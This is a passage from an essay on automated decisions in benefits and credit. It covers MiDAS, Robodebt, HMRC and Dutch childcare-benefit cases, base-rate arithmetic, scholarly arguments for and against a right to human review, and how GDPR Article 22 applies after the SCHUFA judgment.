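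The 44% is also very high for work that people had checked. One explanation is the way the agency calculated wages. Three months earlier, it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Robodebt made the same error on a larger scale. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but until then investigators were using a rule that produced wrong answers, and they had no instruction to distrust it. According to the court, staff could also decide cases with the same logic trees as the computer.

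In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A conversation can correct this sort of error, which accounted for far fewer reversals than the averaging rule did.

Agency staff eventually helped to stop the automatic findings. They told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and around August 2015 she had the function switched off, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. They could judge this because they had seen many cases. In September, the Department of Labor told the agency that federal rules did not permit an automated system to make fraud findings. The agency later began refunding more than $20.8 million. Cahoo and other claimants sued for damages, but the agency's supervisors won on appeal because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established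 law (Sixth Circuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

MiDAS, Robodebt and HMRC's suspensions all counted a failure to reply against the person. Someone who has moved house or never opened the first letter will probably not ask for a review either. If a remedy depends on a request, the people this kind of rule harms most are therefore among the least likely to use it.

### A prediction about a group, applied to one person

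Averaging and logic trees use information about the claimant, while other systems estimate the likelihood of fraud by comparing the claimant with past cases. The legal scholar Michele Gilman says that programmers of fraud tools lack robust data, which leads to high rates of both false alarms and missed fraud (Route Fifty, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). If fraud is rare, even a fairly good tool will flag more honest people than fraudsters.

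Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people whom the system flags, 4,950 are honest, or about 85%. The system wrongly flags only a small share of honest claims, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so it flags more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a flagged claim is fraudulent. The developer could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 95% of claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

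The share of flagged people who are honest also depends on how common fraud is among the people the agency checks. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 9,000 claims correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so only a third of the flagged people would be honest. The people sought in air passenger screening are even rarer, so software of similar accuracy would flag a larger share of innocent people.

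A flag in the original example raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 15%, which justifies checking the claim but not stopping the payments. HMRC's pilot did much better, with 61% of its enquiries ending in a finding of ineligibility, and HMRC took this as support for suspending payments immediately. Still, about two in five of the people who lost their payments during the enquiry were entitled to them.

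A reviewer who opens one flagged claim may see from the evidence that the claimant is honest, but she cannot tell from that file that 85 out of every 100 flagged claimants are honest. She also cannot see the 100 frauds that the system missed, because nobody opens those files. To find both numbers, the agency has to investigate a random sample that includes claims the system did not flag.

If 30 of every 100 loan applicants with Marta's figures would fail to repay, a lender that refuses all of them can be right about the group, but it also refuses 70 people who would have repaid. A reviewer can help only by considering something that distinguishes Marta from the others, such as her new job contract. If the lender refuses her, it will never find out whether she would have repaid. An audit would have to examine applicants whom the lender accepted despite a low score, and a lender that always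 follows the score has none.

### Bias from past data or chosen variables

The Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, and to select applications for officials to review by hand. The model was one part of a larger scandal in which the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which investigated the use of nationality data.

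One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Another was how long the applicant had held a *burgerservicenummer*, the number that identifies each person in dealings with the Dutch state. People born in the Netherlands receive their number as babies and immigrants receive it after they arrive, so an adult with a recent number has probably come from abroad. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government discussed both indicators as uses of nationality and acknowledged that its earlier letters had not explicitly dealt with the second.

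The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the tax authority a total of €2.75 million. The violations included using applicants' nationality for an indicator in the model, without a legal basis, from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality until June 2020.

Officials reviewed the cases that the model selected, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had a high risk score. An official who knows only that something is supposed to be wrong with a file will go looking for it. If the officials had seen a list of the indicators, they might have questioned why citizenship was used to assess applications for help with childcare costs.

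The list would not have shown how strongly the indicator affected the selection. Each file covers one family, perhaps with a missing invoice that justifies a question. The bias shows only in a comparison of how often the model selected Dutch and foreign parents whose applications were otherwise alike. A fair review of the file cannot undo the bias either, because a foreign mother who is cleared has still had to produce paperwork that a Dutch neighbour with the same invoices did not. The Dutch government analysed which citizens the model had sent for manual review from 2014 to 2019 only after making a promise to parliament in December 2021, which was too late to help anyone at the time.

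Even without such an indicator, a system can learn bias from its training records. Imagine 1,000 foreign and 1,000 Dutch parents, with 50 faulty claims in each group. If officials check a random 40% of the foreign parents' claims and a random 10% of the Dutch parents' claims, they will find about 20 faulty claims among the foreign parents and 5 among the Dutch. A model that learns from these findings without allowing for the number of checks will rate foreign parents as four times as risky and send officials back to the same families, where they will find more mistakes and seem to confirm the model. Deleting nationality from the data does not solve this if the data still include a proxy for it, such as the age of the identification number. Officials could discover that the error rates are equal by checking a random sample of all parents, but not by reviewing the selected files more carefully.

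### Human decisions also go wrong

People caused much of what went wrong in these systems, and removing the software would not have eliminated poor judgment at any of the agencies involved. Someone at the Dutch tax authority decided to include citizenship in its system. Michigan officials made the rule that silence meant fraud, and HMRC staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to postpone the payroll check.

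Decisions by staff are also often changed on appeal. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges in Michigan reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of cases. By then MiDAS no longer made fraud findings on its own, although some of the appeals may have concerned older decisions. The figure is not a general error rate for human officials, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case and hearings often bring out facts the agency did not have. But it gives no reason to assume that a decision is sound just because an official made it.

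Software can reduce the unfairness that arises when two examiners treat identical claims differently because one is stricter or tired. Before MiDAS, a consulting firm advised the Michigan agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive for the claimant. The outcome of a claim may then have depended on how lenient the examiner was. MiDAS applied the same steps to everyone, but it also removed the hesitation. The later reversal of 85% of its findings suggests that examiners had reason to hesitate.

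Consistency also makes errors easier to trace and repair. The Dutch regulator could date the model's use of nationality to the month, whereas an official who privately distrusts foreigners leaves little evidence. After HMRC restored the payroll check, it could reinstate 5,327 payments automatically within weeks, without waiting for each parent to argue their case.

The best recent evidence in favour of automated selection comes from the same HMRC programme. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries led to a finding that the claimant was ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. For every 100 ineligible claimants found, about 64 eligible ones faced enquiries in the pilot and 100 did in the other checks. This shows that combining a computer match with an experienced employee's check can bother fewer eligible claimants than the existing method. HMRC also uses data to choose cases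 for its other checks, so the figures don't compare machines with people.

The 2025 rollout kept the match but weakened the human involvement, and it did worse than the pilot. To compare like with like, the National Audit Office counted the cases that the payroll check had removed in both periods. On that basis, the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone, so the missing check may not explain all of it.

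Governments know about these failures and have continued to automate benefits. Michigan now uses AI to process applications for food assistance, and Gilman argues that human reviewers there need to understand the limits of such systems so that they do not defer to them too much. HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026. At first it opened only 50 new cases a week and had a separate team check how each one was handled. It added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data, and staff again check payroll records before they contact anyone. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, so a parent who was only on holiday can prove it before losing any money.

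## Why being able to persuade a human decision-maker matters

Marta can prove that the unpaid debt in her file belongs to another woman, but the software that refused her loan cannot take her proof into account. The right to human intervention is partly meant to give people in her position someone they can persuade. Scholars have defended this as a matter of individual justice, of due process, and of being judged by someone who could be in the same position. The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks the case for a human decision-maker is weak and would rather give people a right to a better machine.

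### What a scoring model can consider

A scoring model calculates its result from a fixed list of inputs. Suppose the lender's model uses income, time at the current address and number of unpaid debts. Marta's credit record shows one unpaid debt, so her score is low. She then sends the lender a copy of her identity card and a letter from the creditor naming the other woman. The record still shows one debt, so running the model again produces the same score. Her letter can change the result only if somebody reads it, believes it and changes the number of unpaid debts to zero.

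If the debt were Marta's own, there would be no error to correct, and she could only point to her new job contract. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish these two situations in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A namesake's debt is an incorrect input, while the job contract is what they call overruling evidence, a fact outside the model's inputs that would reverse the decision if the lender considered it.

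Say the lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 70% of applicants with Marta's recorded figures repay. By that standard, the model is right to refuse her. But Marta also has a new permanent contract, and if 90% of applicants with the same figures and such a contract repay, the lender should approve her. Both percentages are true, but the second takes more of Marta's situation into account.

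Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses the extra evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who ignores it. The proof assumes that the decision-maker estimates the probabilities perfectly in both cases, but real reviewers do not. Lenders also rarely have a model for whatever fact an applicant brings up. Marta would have to explain why her contract makes repayment more likely, and the two sides would probably negotiate.

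Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that leaving out such facts changes the decision itself, because automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers. The lender wanted to know whether Marta would repay, but its software only calculates how often people with her figures have repaid.

### Individual justice

Many people who want humans involved in automated decisions assume that each case should be judged on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. The argument holds only if people are owed this assessment and humans can give it while statistical models cannot.

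The problem with relying on statistics, as Binns (2018) points out in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, is that a pattern in a population does not explain any one person's behaviour. Even if every previous borrower with Marta's figures had defaulted, she might still repay. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts algorithms, whose authority comes from what is true of populations, with a legal tradition of carefully evaluating the individual.

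A lender could respond by collecting more data, for example by adding a field for job contracts. Binns answers that the necessary data may never exist, for instance because the lender has always refused people with low scores.

People generalise too, which is the harder problem for individual justice. An employee who thinks Marta's contract makes her a safer borrower is relying on what usually happens when people have steady jobs. Lending decisions are predictions, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict repayment without learning from other borrowers. If individual justice rules out all generalising, a loan officer cannot provide it either.

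A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. On this version, Marta is entitled to have the decision-maker consider every relevant fact about her, including facts nobody anticipated when designing the form. A person can do this, unlike a model with a fixed list of inputs. The reviewer may still generalise, but only from the whole case.

Binns also sees a conflict between individual justice and both consistency and non-discrimination, since two reviewers may judge similar cases differently. Applicants may receive individual justice unequally. Someone who writes a clear letter in the lender's language may get a more careful review than an equally reliable borrower who writes badly.

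### Judgment by someone who could be in the same position

The argument from individual justice would weaken if machines learned to take in any fact and weigh it better than people do. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that would still hold even then. They expect the usual reason, that humans catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves.

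"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of that kind. Its main example is the criminal jury, where a juror has reason to take the defendant's situation seriously because she could one day be a defendant herself. Software cannot go to prison, so it cannot judge from that position, however accurate it is. The paper suggests that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

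This theory is about citizens governing themselves, so it doesn't fit Marta's lender well, because a lender does not govern her. The employee who reviews her file might still be more careful because she may need a loan herself some day. The theory applies more naturally to a benefits office, although an official with a secure salary may find it hard to imagine needing benefits.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be exposed to decisions like their own but doubts that machines must be too. The exposure serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if we want judges to share the defendant's risks so that they do not become careless or cruel, a machine that was reliably neither would not need to share them.

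Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that machines cannot show mercy, even in principle. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and think that being open to a reversal of roles makes it possible. A program could reduce every tenth penalty or waive debts below a certain amount, but they would not count this as mercy.

Huq had already objected that nobody has a right to mercy, since an official may by definition withhold it. But a person can still have a right to ask for it. A prisoner may be entitled to petition for a pardon that the head of state is free to refuse, and the petition would be pointless if nobody with the power to grant the pardon read it.

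### Contestation as due process

Due process is the American constitutional principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. It usually includes a chance to contest the decision. American proposals for regulating AI have mostly focused on the system as a whole, for instance by requiring audits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and see merit in applying it to private companies too.

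The main premise is that whoever exercises significant power over a person should have to answer that person's objections. This does not require that humans have better judgment or that the decision-maker share the person's risks. Marta should be able to challenge the refusal because it affects her and may be wrong, just as she could challenge a refusal by a loan officer. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller found a similar attitude in 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submissions disagreed about what contesting a decision involves, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals, and they expected the same processes as for human decisions. Most came from academics and businesses, and few people subject to such decisions took part.

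An explanation alone does not make a decision contestable. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the reason but cannot check whether the lender assessed her data correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about how the system worked. Challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases with at least partial access to such evidence, and in one of the 11 without access. Six of the cases that failed despite full access concerned online platforms, which American law shields from liability.

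The gap is very large, but it probably reflects the strength of the cases more than the effect of access. Lawyers are more likely to pursue evidence in a promising case. Stewart also did all the coding alone and, in borderline cases, counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with such claims would tend to win more often anyway. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success, and bases the argument for access on procedural fairness.

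Individual challenges may also help people who never complain. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call contestability a valuable way to discover systemic errors. But the organisation may not correct those errors. Under Robodebt, the government kept averaging incomes despite the tribunal's decisions.

### Huq's case against a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers a case much like Marta's. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq finds the case troubling but does not think it justifies a general right to a human decision. The article is mainly about decisions by American public authorities, but some of its arguments also apply to private lenders.

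Huq doubts that taking part in a decision is valuable if it cannot change the result. A hearing before an official can be humiliating, especially in a crowded welfare system where the official ranks people quickly, airs their failings or simply dislikes them. People avoid this when a machine decides. Human reasoning can also be as opaque as software. Huq suspects that any remaining wish to deal with a person may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share.

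Participation that can change the result is a stronger ground for the right, but Huq thinks it may do more harm than good. Reviewers reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and the people who ask for a review include those with a good case and those with a convincing false story. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Its reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals she sees and 10% of the correct ones. If 80 wrongly refused applicants and 200 correctly refused applicants ask for a review, she corrects 56 errors and makes 20 new ones, so the right to a review reduces the total number of errors. If only 20 wrongly refused applicants ask, along with the same 200 others, she corrects 14 errors and still makes 20, so the total rises even though her judgment is no worse.

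Huq's real-world example is the American federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that they no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found larger racial disparities too. Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove the sentences were wrong. Huq also cites more direct evidence from a study in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall.

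Sometimes new facts should make no difference. If the law sets an income limit for a benefit, an applicant above the limit gains nothing by telling an official about her other circumstances. If something important is often missing from a model's inputs, Huq would rather have its designers add it for everyone than have reviewers correct the result for those who complain.

Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives people a 70% chance of repaying, for example, about 70 of every 100 should repay. Huq uses the term more broadly for a tool that meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. Courts would enforce the right, and audits would test the system as a whole. Huq would still keep machines out of decisions that have too little data or that involve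 ethical judgment, as many court cases do.

### What Huq's proposal leaves out

Statistical calibration would not help Marta. Suppose 1,000 applicants have records showing an unpaid debt, and 700 of them would repay a new loan. In 20 of these files, the debt belongs to somebody else, and 19 of those 20 applicants would repay. The model gives all 1,000 a 70% chance of repaying, which is correct for the group whether or not anybody finds the 20 mistakes.

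Huq's broader definition helps a little more. Industry standards could prevent many such errors by requiring lenders and credit agencies to match birth dates as well as names. Better training data would not remove another woman's debt from Marta's file. Some mistakes would remain, and Huq's answer to the people they affect is that an error wrongs them only if the system was flawed. Criminal courts similarly accept that they will convict some innocent people, but they also let convicted people appeal, even when the trial followed all the rules.

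Huq's worry about unnecessary reviews also depends on the machine already being fairly good. Michigan later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone. If 100 people with such findings had asked for a review, the reviewer in the example above would have corrected about 60 errors and made one or two new ones. Michigan should have repaired the system, as Huq would say, but the automatic findings continued for almost two years, and people needed a remedy in the meantime.

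The argument that new facts are irrelevant under a fixed rule works for an income limit but not for Marta's loan. Whether the debt is hers matters under any sensible version of the lender's rule. Her job contract matters because the lender wants borrowers who repay. As Freiesleben and colleagues emphasise, she can argue from the lender's aims without asking it to adopt hers.

Huq also concedes that the kind of evidence matters when an official decides what somebody did. Suppose someone's laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and looks at it has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had shown one. Huq thinks statistics are an acceptable basis for predictions, but that evidence like the friend's matters for penalties, because penalties that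 do not depend on what people did will not deter them. Huq sees this as a concern for the state more than for the individual, and thinks it seldom arises, since most official uses of machine learning are predictions.

But many of the harmful decisions described in the last section were about past events. Michigan accused claimants of lying, and HMRC inferred that parents had moved abroad. A payslip or a conversation is direct evidence about such events. Whether Marta ran up a particular debt is also a question about the past, even though the lender asks it to make a prediction.

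Huq's objections are therefore strong against a rule that a human should make every important decision, but weaker against a right to have someone consider evidence that the machine could not. Audits and individual reviews can also work together. Huq accepts that reviews may help detect systemic problems, and Kaminski and Urban propose their right as a supplement to regulating whole systems. The remaining conflict is over money and staff, since whoever reviews Marta's letter can't spend that time testing the model.

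### Do people feel more fairly treated?

In an experiment that Binns helped to run, participants read about hypothetical automated decisions, accompanied by different kinds of explanation, and judged how just the decisions were. One participant made the argument from individual justice, objecting to a loan refusal based on earlier borrowers because the applicant "isn't the same person". The type of explanation mattered mainly to participants who saw several types and could compare them. The experiment varied the explanations and did not test whether offering a human reviewer would have made the refusal seem fairer.

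Research on courts and police associated with Tom Tyler links a chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. If the effect is real, being heard could benefit even people who lose. It could also make a useless procedure popular, since a lender whose staff listened kindly but never changed a decision might still get good ratings for fairness.

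An appeal procedure can also frustrate people. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, which both people and software carry out. Of these, 230 had appealed a moderation decision. Many had trouble doing so, often because the platform gave them no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer.

People do not always prefer to deal with a human. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare applicants might feel similar relief. But most patients in a 2018 survey preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. In the same year, Flint, Michigan, gave up a successful machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. Residents may have trusted the new process more, but the people who took over found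 far fewer defective pipes.

### Could a chatbot hear the objection?

Unlike the scoring model, a conversational AI system can read Marta's letter. Suppose the lender gives the system access to its files and the power to change decisions. The system compares the birth dates, removes the debt and runs the score again. Marta has now changed the result by giving a reason, without involving an employee.

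This would answer much of the argument that people need to be able to bring in new facts. The fixed list of inputs is a limitation of one kind of software, not of machines in general. Stewart and Freiesleben and colleagues already propose letting people test a decision system with changed inputs, which also requires no human reviewer. Marta could enter zero debts and see whether the lender would approve her. If so, she would know that she had to prove she had no debts.

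The job contract is a harder test because the system would have to decide how much an unanticipated fact should count, without giving in to people who are merely persistent. A chatbot that gave way to anyone who objected often enough would let applicants influence decisions, but it would also reward the convincing false stories that worry Huq. A human reviewer faces the same difficulty, so the comparison depends on whether the reviewer or the system is better at telling good reasons from bad ones.

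This would probably not be individual justice in Binns's sense, because the chatbot's judgment also comes from patterns in other people's data. A sufficiently capable system could provide individual justice in the weaker sense, which requires only that the decision-maker consider the whole case.

Role-reversibility, the principle that decision-makers should themselves be liable to face the kind of decision they make, gives a firmer reason to keep a human involved. An automated system will never need a loan, however well it responds to an applicant. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez restated their theory in 2023 partly because generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was spreading into finance and law. They would keep some decisions for humans even if machines were demonstrably better by every measure of results, though they are more concerned with courts than with lenders.

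The due process argument concerns who is accountable when the chatbot refuses Marta. She can argue with it, but it cannot lose its job or defend the refusal in court, so somebody at the lender has to answer for the result. The 1990 complaint about "data shadows" was that people would lose their influence over decisions, and a good chatbot might restore that influence. But the Commission's concern in 1992 was that officials would hand their responsibility to the machine, and a lender that let one program review another would be doing that. Under the present Article 22, Marta could still ask for human intervention.

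## Which automated decisions are covered

Article 22 applies to the refusal of Marta's loan only if the refusal meets three conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) listed them in its *SCHUFA* judgment, officially *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The refusal has to count as a decision, software alone has to have made it, and its effects on Marta have to be legal or similarly significant. Even an unfair refusal falls outside the article if it fails any of these conditions, but the GDPR's general rules on personal data still apply.

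### A decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) starts from Bygrave's account of the word's ordinary meaning, in which deciding about a person involves taking a particular attitude or stance towards them. Bygrave distinguishes this from steps that merely prepare or support a decision. For example, refusing someone a loan is clearly a decision, unlike storing their application form.

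A harder case is a bank that blocks a customer's payment after its monitoring software flags it as possible money laundering. Blocking the payment is a decision about the customer. The monitoring is arguably only the processing that precedes that decision, but the flag is already an assessment of the customer, and the bank may have a policy of blocking every payment the software flags.

The CJEU reads "decision" broadly. It relies on Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", and concludes that even the result of a creditworthiness calculation can be a decision. A number can therefore qualify if its effect on the person is serious enough. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had put this more directly, in Davis and Schwemer's translation: "The decisive factor is the effect that the 'decision' has on the person concerned." The first condition therefore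 overlaps heavily with the third.

### Based solely on automated processing

The second condition depends on whether a human took a meaningful part in the decision. In one Austrian case, a service company applied online for an energy contract on a man's behalf in October 2023. Within a minute, the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, emailed to welcome him as a new customer and then to refuse him because of his credit rating, which its system had meanwhile obtained from the credit agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), concluded that no person could have checked the application, queried the database, made the decision and written the message in that time.

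A Berlin solar company's decisions are harder to classify because its staff take part in them. The company finances solar systems over 20 to 25 years, so it wants to know whether customers will pay. According to PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits*, the company's review department follows written guidelines and considers the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the score of a partner who also signs, negative credit entries, home ownership and whether the roof is suitable. In May 2024 the company turned a man down and told him his SCHUFA score was the reason.

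If the guidelines tell staff to refuse everyone below a certain score, the refusal is probably solely automated, because the employee who applies them uses no judgment of her own. If she may approve a homeowner despite a poor score, she is making the decision. Berlin's administrative court did not resolve this question when it ruled on the case on 28 May 2026. It upheld the Berlin regulator's warning on other grounds, mainly that the company had no lawful basis for checking the man's credit so early. The company's privacy notice had told customers that the check would happen after they received a preliminary plan for their system. A person can therefore sometimes successfully challenge a credit check without proving that any automated decision took place.

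### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's legal position, such as by denying them a social benefit. Refusing someone a loan counts instead as a similarly significant effect, and so does locking an Uber driver out of the app, because the driver loses income. Europe's regulators think most targeted advertising affects people too little to qualify.

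The Austrian supplier argued that its refusal had no significant effect either, because the service company had found the man another contract. The Datenschutzbehörde found that this contract was less favourable. After he complained, the supplier offered him different terms, but only in January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, and by then he had signed with a competitor. The authority found a breach of Article 22, so it must have considered the effect significant enough.

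The supplier was right that a refusal matters less when a dozen other companies sell the same electricity. But if having alternatives were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, the article would rarely cover refused loans, because most applicants can try another lender. Marta's next lender may also buy its scores from the same agency, so the alternatives may be less independent than they look.

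### When a score feeds a human decision

Suppose an employee at Marta's lender reads the credit agency's score and then refuses the loan. If the refusal is the only decision, a human made it and Article 22 may not apply. If the score is also a decision, a machine made that decision alone, and the credit agency is responsible for it. Davis and Schwemer call this the problem of "locating decisions", a phrase they take from Binns and Veale.

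Shortly before the CJEU ruled, Davis and Schwemer argued that nothing in the text limits Article 22 to the last decision in a process. In their view, the article covers an earlier step only if that step is fully automated and has serious enough effects by itself. One objection is that this makes the word "solely" pointless, because the article would then reach processes in which a human makes a considered final choice. They reply that the human's choice stays outside the article.

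The CJEU case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said the lenders it supplied made the actual decisions. The regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

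The Court considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not demand information about the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. Even if the lender's refusal was automated, the lender could not supply the information, since it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The other requirements of Article 22 would not apply to the scoring either, although the score largely determined whether she got the loan. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use it to circumvent the article.

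The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. When banks use a score this way, an agency may calculate it only if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies.

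The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies without individuals having to invoke it. This settled the dispute over the nature of the rule in favour of the regulators' reading and against Bygrave's.

Hamburg's data protection authority drew a wider conclusion on the day of the judgment. In its *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the authority's head, Fuchs, calls the ruling "of ground-breaking importance for AI-based decisions". The court's reasoning extends beyond credit. If an outside firm's software ranks 300 job applicants and the employer reads only the top ten applications, the ranking has already eliminated the other 290 without anyone at the employer deciding to reject them.

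### What "strongly" means

The CJEU did not say how much a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took the word "strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court writes that the score must play "a determining role". A score that leads to refusal in almost all cases meets both descriptions, but the Court did not say whether a score is covered if it leads to refusal in 60% of cases, or if it is one of several factors that an employee weighs.

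The share of refusals is also a poor measure of reliance. One lender might refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but 90 of them would have been refused anyway because their incomes are too low, so the score changes the result for five people. A second lender might automatically approve existing customers, who make up 30 of its 100 low-scoring applicants, and refuse the other 70 because of the score alone. The second lender refuses fewer people but relies on the score far more. To measure reliance, a court would need the lender's records to find out how many applicants would have received a different answer with a better score.

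Davis and Schwemer imagine an even harder example from public administration, in which a program helps an official decide on a welfare claim by retrieving similar past cases. The program gives no score or recommendation. But if it mostly retrieves refusals and the official follows precedent, its selection may have determined the result. This would be difficult to prove for any particular claimant, because the official also read the file.

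It is also unclear whether the test concerns lenders' usual practice or the individual refusal. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks usually act, but according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court then had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the specific case. The two can differ, for example if a bank that nearly always follows the score rejected one low-scoring applicant because she forged a payslip.

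The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on its customers' conduct. The same score may be an automated decision for one lender but not for another, depending on how each uses it, which the agency may not know. KSV1870 argued this in the Austrian case, saying that it only passed on information and had no influence over the supplier's criteria. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports that KSV1870's contracts required customers to guarantee compliance with data protection law and to cover the company's liability.

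The Datenschutzbehörde held that Article 22 applied to KSV1870 because the supplier had used the score as a decisive criterion, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. It prohibited the agency from calculating such scores about the man for use in automated decisions without his consent. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, announced the decision as a win in September 2025.

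Yet the authority dismissed his Article 22 complaint against the supplier, which had turned him away. It did find that the supplier should have told him about its automated decision-making, so it presumably regarded the refusal as an automated decision that one of the exceptions allowed.

Treating the score as the decision creates a practical difficulty, because a reviewer at a credit agency can correct the score but cannot offer an electricity contract. The person affected may also need a reviewer at the supplier to reconsider the contract. In this case, KSV1870 had the man's score checked by hand and improved it after he objected, but the supplier's new offer came too late to be useful.

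### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted data about the automated systems that affected their work, including those that had led to some of them losing their accounts. Some of their requests depended on whether Article 22 applied, because a company has to explain the logic of decisions the article covers.

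Uber argued that staff had reviewed the dismissals, but the court regarded this human involvement as little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated decisions. SCHUFA's score might have counted as a decision even if its customers' loan officers had been conscientious, whereas Uber's final step lacked meaningful human involvement. Davis and Schwemer nevertheless cite the Uber and Ola rulings to support their view that processing before a dismissal can fall under Article 22.

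The drivers did not get the information immediately after winning. *Uber fined 584000 in robofiring case for lack of transparency* reports that in October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order and imposed €584,000 in penalties. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) adds that the money was for the dismissed drivers and that Uber would owe a further €4,000 for each day it did not comply.

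### The 2026 fine on Uber

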